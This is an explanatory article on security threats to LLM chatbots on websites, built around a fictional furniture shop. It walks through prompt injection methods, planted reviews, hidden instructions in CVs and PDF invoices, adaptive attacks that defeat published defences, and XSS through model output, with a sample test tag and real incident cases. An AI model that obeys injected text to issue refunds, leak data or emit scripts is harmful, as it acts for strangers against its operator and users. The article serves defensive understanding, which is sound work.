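# Threats to web applications built on language models, and which to deal with first

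## How a web page with a language model works, and what can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. It can answer questions in ordinary language because a good continuation of a question is an answer, and many organisations now put one behind a text box on their websites. A visitor types a question, the site sends it to the model, and the page displays the model's reply. The organisation that runs the page, called the operator, usually rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI.

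These pages are common, and a fair number are neglected. For *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues searched an archive of the public web for 17 off-the-shelf chatbot plugins and found them on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The count leaves out the larger commercial platforms, such as Zendesk. When the team visited 200 of the sites, the chatbot worked on 125.

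A hostile visitor to a web page with a language model can steer the model away from its instructions. The page can run an attacker's code in someone's browser or expose private records. A customer can act on a false answer, and strangers can use the model for their homework at the operator's expense or run up the bill until the service stops. Few operators can deal with all of these threats at once, and the sensible order depends heavily on what the page can do.

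### One question, there and back

The example throughout is a made-up furniture shop whose help page receives 20,000 questions a month. The page comes in two versions. Version A only answers questions, and only the visitor who asked sees the answer. Version B also reads customer reviews, looks up orders and issues refunds.

Suppose a visitor to Version A asks whether a sofa can be returned after 30 days. The browser sends the question to a server. Some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined use the website's own server, which contacts the provider with a key that the operator pays for. Others use the plugin company's server, and the company charges a regular fee and deals with the provider itself.

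Either way, the server builds a longer text, called the prompt, around the question. It normally opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, here to act as a furniture shop's help assistant, be polite, and stick to the shop's products and policies. The server may then search a store of documents for passages that resemble the question and paste in the best matches, here the returns policy. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The server also includes earlier messages from the conversation, because the model needs them to understand follow-up questions.

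The provider's software cuts the prompt into tokens. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The provider bills by the token, so longer prompts and answers cost more. The operator's instructions and the visitor's words reach the model in one stream, and prompt injection works because models cannot reliably tell them apart.

The answer then travels back through the server to the browser, where the page's code inserts it for the visitor to read. On the way in or out, the operator may run a guardrail, a check outside the main model that blocks or changes text, often with a smaller model trained to classify it. (Usage varies: Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, apply the word to instructions that developers build into the model itself during the later stages of training.)

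Version B needs tools, which are functions the model can call. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a tutorial from a web-security company, sets out the usual sequence. For a visitor who reports a broken lamp and wants a refund on order 4417, it would run roughly like this:

1. The server sends the model the prompt along with a description of each tool and the details it requires.
2. The model outputs a structured request to look up order 4417.
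3. The server runs the lookup, adds the order record to the prompt and calls the model again.
4. The model outputs a request to refund the order.
5. The server issues the refund, adds the confirmation to the prompt and calls the model once more.
6. The model writes the reply that the visitor reads.

The model only produces text, and the shop's own code turns that text into a refund. The operator can therefore put a check between the two, such as a rule that a refund goes only to the logged-in customer who placed the order. PortSwigger also recommends a confirmation step, because visitors may not know which functions the model is calling on their behalf. Without such checks, the visitor can in effect use the refund tool directly, and PortSwigger advises treating every function the model can call as open to the public.

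### Where untrusted text enters and where output takes effect

Security engineers often begin by drawing a system as a data flow diagram and marking its trust boundaries, where data crosses between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, the security consultant GTKlondike draws three for a typical LLM application. They separate the model from the outside world of visitors, web pages and emails, from the functions on the server, and from private data. GTKlondike treats the visitor's text as untrusted when it crosses the first boundary on the way in, and the model's output as untrusted on the way out, because anyone who can shape the input can also shape the output.

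In Version A, the question is the obvious route for an attack, and the conversation history can be another. Kaya and colleagues studied 17 plugins. Eight of them, running on about 8,000 sites, kept the history in the visitor's browser and accepted it back with each new question without checking whether it had been changed. A visitor to one of these sites can add replies the model never gave, or messages made to look like the operator's instructions, before sending the history back.

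Version B can also be attacked through reviews and tool results. Customers write the reviews, and a review reaches the model while it is answering somebody else. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product-review page with a hidden passage that claims the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator, then tells the model to call the payment tool. Tool results can carry instructions too. An order record may include a delivery note that a customer typed, even though the record looks like the shop's own data.

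A shopkeeper may believe that the page's chatbot uses only the shop's own documents when it also uses text from third parties. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could fill their document store by copying text from the website, and they copied customer reviews along with product descriptions. Kaya and colleagues checked a random selection of e-commerce sites by hand and found that about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to third-party text.

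Output takes effect in fewer places:

- The browser displays it, and may run any code it contains if the page does not neutralise that code first.
- The visitor reads it and may act on it.
- In Version B, the server carries out the tool requests.
- Every token adds to the bill, whatever its content.

A copy may also go into a log. GTKlondike assumes that operators store conversations to debug and improve their systems. If the shop's staff open that log in a browser, the person who asked is no longer the only one who sees the answer, and Version A loses one of its main protections.

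Writers differ on whether to treat the model as a trusted component. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, counts the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the system prompt as trusted. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, nccdavid (2024) advises designers to treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it any access they would deny an attacker. The disagreement matters less than it appears to, because *SoK* also advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Trusting the weights means trusting that nobody has tampered with them, which is no reason to trust the output. The two works also take similar views of guardrails. *SoK* considers built-in guardrails helpful but insufficient, and nccdavid considers a second model that monitors the first a useful extra layer but a poor main defence.

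### Assets, vulnerabilities and likelihood

The remaining terms come from ordinary risk assessment. In the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an asset is anything the organisation values, including intangibles such as its reputation. The shop's assets include its customer records, the money it can refund, its monthly model budget and its reputation. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or in a procedure that something or someone could exploit, such as a refund tool that never checks who placed the order.

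Likelihood combines the estimated chance that an event will begin within a stated period with the estimated chance that it will then do harm. Severity, which NIST calls impact, is how bad the result is if the threat succeeds. Risk depends on likelihood and severity, but NIST prescribes no formula for combining them, and it allows separate figures for separate kinds of harm instead of a single score. Priority, the order in which an operator should act, depends on both the risk and the cost of each defence.

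*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), a study of attacks that reach ordinary web flaws through a language model, distinguishes vulnerability from likelihood, which people often confuse. Models varied widely in susceptibility, and the paper concludes that the vulnerability is in the surrounding application, while the chance of a successful attack depends strongly on the model. If the furniture shop switches to a less susceptible model, fraudulent refunds become less likely, but the refund tool remains unchecked. Removing the tool would prevent the model from issuing refunds at all. NIST observes that an organisation without a database system runs no risk from SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into database queries. Likewise, no prompt can make Version A issue a refund, because it has no refund tool.

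Some events are close to certain, and for these NIST suggests considering how often they happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one answer in 200 on the help page is wrong and that one wrong answer in 50 costs a visitor money. Then the expected number of losses is

20,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 2 a month,

without anybody having attacked anything.

### Harm without an attacker

NIST's definitions differ on whether those two losses count as the result of a threat. Most of the definitions under *threat* in the agency's glossary cover only harm that comes through unauthorised access, through the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. They exclude a wrong answer about sofa returns because it involves none of these, not because it lacks an attacker, since the NIST guide lists human error, equipment failure and accidents among its sources of threat.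 But the glossary entry also includes a much wider definition, any potential cause of unacceptable asset loss, which easily covers the wrong answer.

GTKlondike argues that made-up answers are a known limitation to plan around rather than a vulnerability, because models produce them by the same next-token prediction that produces correct answers. But the same reasoning would exclude prompt injection, which comes first on GTKlondike's list of vulnerabilities. Prompt injection also follows from how models process text, and GTKlondike concedes that little can be done about it directly.

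A better argument for the narrow sense is the division of labour. Security teams know how to find and fix software flaws, and a model can give a wrong answer without one. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched nine of ten LLM risks to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software flaws. Misinformation had no entry because it stems from the way models generate text. An operator could cite this as a reason to give the problem to another department, but it also means a security review based on the catalogue will miss misinformation.

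The ten risks come from the 2025 list by the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used security guidance. The list takes a broad view of risk that includes harm no attacker causes. In one scenario in OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, a company offers a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses in court.

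The wide sense of "threat" suits an operator better, because one budget has to cover all these harms and an accidental loss costs as much as a deliberate one. From here on, a threat is any circumstance or event that could damage something the operator or its visitors value, with or without an attacker. The distinction can matter little in practice. When Kaya and colleagues visited sites, they found 37 chatbots that appeared on the page but did not work, 13 of which had run out of their OpenAI quota. Hostile traffic may have used up some of these quotas and neglect may explain the others, but in both cases the customer found a chatbot that did not work.

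### The threat classes

Prompt injection is untrusted text that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. It is direct if the visitor types it and indirect if it is in material the model reads, such as a review. Unsafe display means the page inserts the model's output without neutralising code in it, so the code runs in the viewer's browser, a flaw known as cross-site scripting (XSS). Leaked data is information that reaches someone with no right to it, such as another customer's order. Reputational and legal harm arises when the model's answer is false or offensive, or promises something the operator never meant to offer. Off-topic use means using the model for tasks the operator did not provide it for. Cost exhaustion is use that runs up the model bill or uses up the quota. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*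 summarises, also includes supply-chain risks and poisoned data and models, which mostly start upstream of the help page.

| Threat | Who acts | What suffers damage | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A hostile visitor | The operator's control of the model and its tools | Mainly the operator |
| Indirect prompt injection | The author of a review or other text | The same, during someone else's visit | Another visitor, the operator or both |
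| Unsafe display | Anyone who can steer the output | The viewer's browser session | The viewer |
| Leaked data | A hostile visitor, or nobody if the server fetches the wrong record | Confidential records | The people in the records, then the operator |
| Reputational and legal harm | Often nobody; sometimes a visitor hunting for a screenshot | Visitors' decisions, the operator's name and legal position | The misled visitor, the operator or both |
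| Off-topic use | A visitor, often without ill intent | The model budget | The operator |
| Cost exhaustion | An attacker, a heavy user or a faulty script | The model budget and the service itself | The operator, and visitors who get no answer |

Prompt injection is a method of attack, while most of the other rows describe the harm that follows one. A planted review that makes Version B refund a stranger's order is both an injection and a theft, and the same method could also produce a leak or an embarrassing screenshot. NIST recommends analysing whole sequences of events because attackers can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others.

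A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training is meant to prevent. Kaya and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection by the parties involved. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get past the provider's safeguards, whereas prompt injection also involves the operator. For example, a visitor who gets the furniture shop's assistant to write a love poem has broken the shop's rules but not the provider's.

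## Prompt injection

The textbook example of prompt injection is a translation page. A developer writes a system prompt to make the model translate whatever follows from English into French, and the server adds each visitor's text below it. If a visitor types a request to answer in the English of an eighteenth-century pirate, the model follows the request instead of translating it.

The correct output was a French sentence about wanting to hear pirate talk. The developer meant the visitor's words as material to translate, but the model received one text containing two requests, and following the later one is a plausible way to continue it. No software malfunctioned, since the server sent what it was programmed to send.

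The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The programmer Simon Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes it as an attack on applications built on top of language models. For example, an attacker might make an application respond in pirate English when its developer wanted French. Pirate English is harmless, and any model may produce it on request, so the response is a failure only because it isn't what the developer wanted.

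### Why SQL injection has a complete fix

Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem for nearly 30 years in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the furniture shop's order page builds its database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types as an order number. If a visitor types 4417 followed by a fragment of SQL, the fragment becomes part of the command, and the database may return everybody's orders.

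Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, roughly "find the order whose number is ___", and the database works out the command's structure before it uses the visitor's text. It then treats that text only as a value for the gap. If the text contains SQL, the database looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none. The developer doesn't need a list of known attacks, because the method works equally well against new ones.

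A prompt has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce a separation that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Markers, special training and filters all try to add the missing separation.

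David C suggests comparing the model instead to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. In Version B of the help page, a stranger who writes a review cannot issue refunds, but the model can request one, and a planted review might get it to do so. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no repair removes the risk. The operator should therefore treat the model's tools as open to attackers, as PortSwigger also advises. If the business cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

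David C says there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed, but the argument concerns how current models process text, so it does not rule out a fix through a quite different design. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in being more optimistic, also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks now succeed far less often in tests, but this is a much weaker assurance than a parameterised query gives, because the next attack may not resemble the ones tested.

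David C also warns that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after most websites had come to depend on databases but before many had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Language models are now spreading through web applications much as databases did.

### Direct, indirect and stored injection

The pirate request is a direct injection because the visitor typed it. A forged conversation history, which Kaya and colleagues found some plugins would accept, is also a direct injection because it comes from the visitor's browser.

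*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which an attacker without access to someone else's session influences it through text that the model reads. Most people had previously assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that text on the page could steer the chatbot even when a human reader could not see it. An attacker might leave such text on a public page for a model to retrieve, or send it in an email that a model will process.

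An indirect injection is also a stored one if the operator's system saves the text and supplies it to the model again on later visits. Customer reviews, delivery notes and a chatbot's long-term memory can all carry stored injections. Greshake and colleagues point out that a compromised model could copy the injection into that memory itself. Unlike the pirate request, which ends with the conversation, a planted review stays until somebody deletes it, and it can affect every visitor whose question causes the server to retrieve it.

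One kind of attack doesn't fit neatly into the direct or indirect category. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who persuade people to copy a piece of text and paste it into a chatbot. The injection is direct because the visitor enters the text, but the visitor is also the victim. When deciding how far to trust a piece of text, an operator should therefore consider who wrote it as well as how it arrived.

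### Jailbreaks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by whose intentions the attack defeats, whereas Kaya and colleagues distinguish them by the parties involved. Nasr and colleagues define a jailbreak as a user acting against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider acting against the user. This works well for a personal assistant that reads its owner's email, but less well for a public web page, where the visitor may be the operator's opponent. The pirate request defeats only the developer's intentions, so it would fall into neither class. Defining injection by the operator's instructions avoids that gap.

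The two can also occur together. A visitor who gets the furniture shop's assistant to explain how to make a weapon has broken both the shop's rules and the provider's. But progress on one does not always bring progress on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor on every injection test, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as a coding and computer-use agent. The responsibilities also differ, because a provider can train a model not to explain weapons to anyone but does not know the shop's refund policy.

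### Two hard cases

If a visitor politely asks the shop's assistant for a love poem and gets one, that is technically a direct prompt injection, because untrusted text has made the model depart from the operator's instructions.

The request for a poem works by the same mechanism as the pirate case, though many people would hesitate to call it an injection because the visitor may not have known about the rule. The server cannot detect intent. If the system prompt had said nothing about scope, the same request would not have been an injection, because there would have been no instruction to depart from, yet the shop would have paid for the same tokens. The label is therefore a poor guide to the harm here, and it makes more sense to treat the poem as off-topic use. The poem does show the operator that an instruction in the system prompt doesn't reliably restrict what the model does.

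The definition excludes ordinary mistakes. If a visitor asks a plain question and the assistant gives the wrong returns period, it has failed to follow an instruction to be accurate, but nothing in the visitor's text caused the error.

In the other case, from David C, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it. David C classes this as indirect injection. That seems right even though the candidate submitted the file on purpose, because the recruiter is the one using the model. If the candidate uploaded the same file to a careers website for feedback, it would be a direct injection and would mislead only the candidate.

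An instruction to the model in a CV is an injection whether or not it is hidden. A line in ordinary black type asking any AI system to approve the candidate would count, though a recruiter would be more likely to notice it. A hidden list of skills the candidate does not have would be dishonest but not an injection, because a model that gives the CV a high score is still doing what the recruiter asked, only with false information.

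A visible sentence claiming that holders of a certain certificate normally go straight to interview is even harder to classify, because it reads as information but may work as an instruction. Nasr and colleagues found similar attacks that succeeded. Some kept the model's task but redefined some of its terms, and others contained nothing obviously harmful. People would disagree about which of these sentences are instructions, so no filter can sort them all correctly.

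### Defences that make injection harder

Most defences try to make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. One approach, which Microsoft uses in a version called spotlighting, marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text and tells the model which is which. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to prioritise real instructions over text in the data that looks like instructions. They can also add a detector, a guardrail that looks for injections.

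Some defences detect an injection by its effect on the model. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. MELON runs the application twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

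Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences of these four kinds. The original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero for attackers, but their tests had usually used a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that adapted to each defence by repeatedly proposing an attack, scoring the result, and using the score to produce better attacks. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

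Ten of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection:

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
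| Detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The other two defences, which target jailbreaks, also failed at least 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human attackers on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

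These figures assume a much better-equipped attacker than a furniture shop is likely to meet. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and their search against the detectors used each detector's confidence scores. They tested whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which probably make up most of what a small shop sees. A detector is therefore worth having if it is cheap and rarely blocks honest customers, but it should not be the only protection for the refund tool.

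The study also gives operators a reason to ask how a seller tested its product, since a near-zero success rate for attacks from a public list is weak evidence of protection. David C is similarly wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether, and of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

### Success rates in 2026

Much of the published data comes from providers, which disclose very different amounts. In spring 2026, the news site VentureBeat compared their safety documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave injection results for four kinds of task. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

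The security firm Gray Swan has a widely used test based on public competitions in indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competitions in a paper written with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. For its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. An attack succeeds if it causes an irreversible harmful action, such as sending out private data or making an unintended payment.

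A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% for coding, and 0.0% for tool use, the setting closest to Version B. Most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts, and the most resistant of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%.

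Such numbers depend heavily on the attacks in the test. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. In between, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic changed the set-up so that older models answered some of the requests.

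Anthropic's coding tests show a much larger effect. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on the test's 40 scenarios, then built a stronger one with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned on. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

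| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of attempts in the first test but only 9% in a second test where the only change was a stronger attacker. Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive, since a real attacker would not get to train on the target. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to cybersecurity, Anthropic passes it to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An operator who uses a similar arrangement needs to know how well the backup model resists injection.

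Extra safeguards can greatly reduce successful attacks. In Anthropic's browser tests, 2.64% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 alone. With the probes and a second check that blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. But those safeguards come with Anthropic's own products, and a shop that rents only the model cannot assume it will get them.

OpenAI's figures show that indirect attacks succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% against direct attacks written by another OpenAI model. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. On the Gray Swan test that Schneier quoted, attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. These figures can all be correct because they cover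 different attacks and different numbers of attempts.

A help page may well run on a smaller and cheaper model than any of these, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface, which a help page doesn't need to do.

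### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each prompt injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100), and an even chance after 69. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, 100 attempts give only about a 10% chance, and it takes 1,000 to reach 63%.

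Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula can overestimate the risk from repeated attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% for 100 attempts, far above the measured 63%.

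The likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. If every attack succeeds on one web page out of 100 and none succeeds on the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times on a randomly chosen page still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Real targets lie between this extreme and the case where attempts are fully independent. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of success for an attacker who only repeats attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that limit, as the adaptive programs in Nasr and colleagues' study did.

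Repeated direct attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. With a stored injection, the attacker can write a single review, and other users trigger the repeated attempts. If 500 customers a month ask about a sofa and the server retrieves the planted review each time, a success rate of 0.1% gives a chance of up to 39% that the injection succeeds in at least one of those conversations.

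### Injections on the open web

Success rates do not measure how often attackers try prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched some 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public archive from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, so roughly one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

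The sites' own operators had planted 81% of these injections, often to confuse or detect automated visitors. One common template contains an instruction to return random numbers. Another 18% were in material such as job postings. Only 220, on 127 pages, came from users through comments and similar content, the route a planted furniture review would take.

That is somewhat reassuring for Version B. But a search for known phrases misses attacks worded differently, and a careful attacker would avoid the known phrases. The archive also dates from 2025, and attackers have more reason to plant reviews as more shops give their models tools.

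Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often such injections work, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Models complied in at most 8% of trials, and the highest rates came from smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its structural markup, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, presumably because the markup helps a model tell a comment from the main text. A shop that reduces its reviews to plain text before adding them to the prompt loses this benefit.

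### Limiting what a misled model can do

Since an attack may eventually succeed, David C gives the most emphasis to ordinary code that limits the consequences. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. It follows that if the prompt contains text from several people, the model should be able to do only what every one of them is allowed to do.

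In Version B, the visitor who broke a lamp may request a refund on order 4417. If the model has read only that visitor's messages and order, it can safely have a tool that refunds that visitor's orders under the shop's normal conditions. The visitor may trick the model, but can gain only what the refund form would also have allowed. (Whether tricking the model in one's own session matters in other ways is a question of severity.) Once the server adds a stranger's review to the prompt, it should remove the model's refund tool, because the stranger has no right to refund anybody's order.

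The shop could follow the rule by splitting the work between two model calls. One reads reviews and answers questions about products, and has no tools. The other handles orders and never sees a review. The server has to keep the two apart, so it cannot paste the first call's answer directly into the second call's prompt, because the answer could contain a planted instruction. The split is less convenient for some customers. Someone who writes that the reviews mention a weak leg, that theirs has just snapped and that they want a refund will have to go through two steps.

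Larger systems can automate this kind of separation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES among Microsoft's defences. FIDES uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules to where it may go. These rules still apply when the model is misled.

None of this controls what the model writes. Khodayari and colleagues found one template, on 359 pages of a single site, instructing the model to send the user to a different website. A planted review could likewise cause Version B to recommend another site to a shopper, even if the model that read the review had no tools. The shopper would see the recommendation in the shop's own chat window.

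## Unsafe display of model output and leaked data

If the page displays the model's answers carelessly, an attacker who plants a review can harm shoppers without persuading them to visit a rival site. A shopper's browser may run code contained in the answer, or send the shopper's details to the attacker while loading an image.

Text from a model needs the same distrust that web developers already give to text typed by strangers, because a stranger may have shaped it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user. The problem can also arise by accident, since a visitor who asks how to write a web page may get an answer containing code that a browser can run.

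### How an answer becomes a script

Web pages are written in HTML, which mixes ordinary text with tags in angle brackets that make the browser show a heading, a link or an image. The page's code can insert the model's answer as plain text, so that any tags appear on the screen as written, or as HTML, so that the browser acts on them. Developers often choose HTML because they want answers with bold type, lists and clickable links.

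Security testers commonly try the tag `<img src=x onerror=alert(1)>`. If the furniture shop's assistant repeats it and the page inserts the answer as HTML, the following happens:

1. The browser reads the tag as a request to display an image named "x".
2. It asks the shop's server for the image, which does not exist.
3. The failure triggers the code after `onerror`, which opens a small alert box.

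An attacker would replace the alert box with harmful code. The browser runs the code as if the shop had written it, so the code can read the page and send requests to the shop's server as the logged-in visitor. It can often also copy the session cookie, a piece of text the server uses to recognise a logged-in visitor. With that cookie, the attacker may be able to use the account without a password.

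None of this requires the model to have tools. Version A's assistant cannot issue refunds, but a script in its chat window could still submit forms elsewhere on the shop's site, including forms the model cannot access.

### From a customer review to another shopper's browser

If the shop asks the model to summarise each product's reviews, an attacker can target other customers by putting code in a review. In PortSwigger's *Lab*, a training exercise with a deliberately vulnerable shop, the attacker uses such a review to delete another customer's account. The lab's review page displays the code harmlessly as text, but its chat window inserts the model's answers as HTML, so the browser can run the code when the model repeats it.

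When a review contains only the test tag, the model in the exercise warns the shopper about harmful code, but the alert box opens anyway. When the review contains only a tag that would delete the shopper's account, the model ignores it. The attacker then puts that tag inside a cheerful sentence about a free T-shirt with the code printed on it. This time the model includes the tag in its answer, and the tag deletes the shopper's account.

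The exercise shows why a shop that already displays reviews safely has to protect the summary separately, but it doesn't measure how common the flaw is.

How often the shop generates the summary affects the pattern of harm from a stored attack like this one. Suppose 1,000 shoppers a day see the summary, and the model has a 0.1% chance of repeating the code each time it writes one. If the model writes a new summary for every shopper, the code runs in about one browser a day. If it writes one summary each morning for everybody, the code runs in all 1,000 browsers on about one day in 1,000. Both average one browser a day, but the shop can check a single daily summary before anyone sees it.

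### When only the attacker sees the answer

If a visitor to Version A gets the assistant to produce a script and nobody else sees the answer, the script runs only in that visitor's browser. Security testers call this self-XSS. The attacker gains very little, since anybody can already run code in their own browser with its developer tools. An attacker could try to persuade a victim to paste the hostile prompt, but that takes much more effort.

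The security firm Pen Test Partners found a flaw of this kind in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists it among four weaknesses, all since fixed. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that Eurostar maintained the chatbot had no connection to customer accounts. If so, the flaw was worth fixing but not alarming.

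Self-XSS is minor only if nobody else opens the conversation and nobody else's text can reach the prompt. With Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, other people could open the conversation. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the outlet's researchers attacked it with one prompt of about 400 characters. The prompt began with an ordinary question about a laptop, then asked for the answer in HTML with an image from an address that didn't exist. When the image failed to load, code in the image tag sent the viewer's cookies to the researchers' server.

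Lenovo's server saved that answer in the conversation history. The attacker could then ask for a human agent, and the code would run again when the agent opened the chat. With the agent's session cookie, an attacker could log in to the support system as that agent and possibly read other customers' conversations. Cybernews thought the flaw might also allow commands to be run on Lenovo's systems, but did not test this. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) is dated 18 August 2025. Lenovo fixed the flaw and said the researchers' private warning let it do so without putting customers at risk.

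A business bank's chatbot failed the second condition. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how a tester at the firm, which is a customer of the unnamed bank, made the chatbot run a script within two minutes. The bank at first classed the flaw as affecting only the user's own session, but the chatbot also read documents and bank transactions, which other people can write.

The testers hid the code in white text in a PDF invoice. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee, the code ran in the customer's banking session. In the demonstration it only retrieved the customer's email address. A real attacker could have sent the bank any request the customer could, and only multi-factor authentication (the extra code or approval that banks ask for) could have stopped them from emptying the account.

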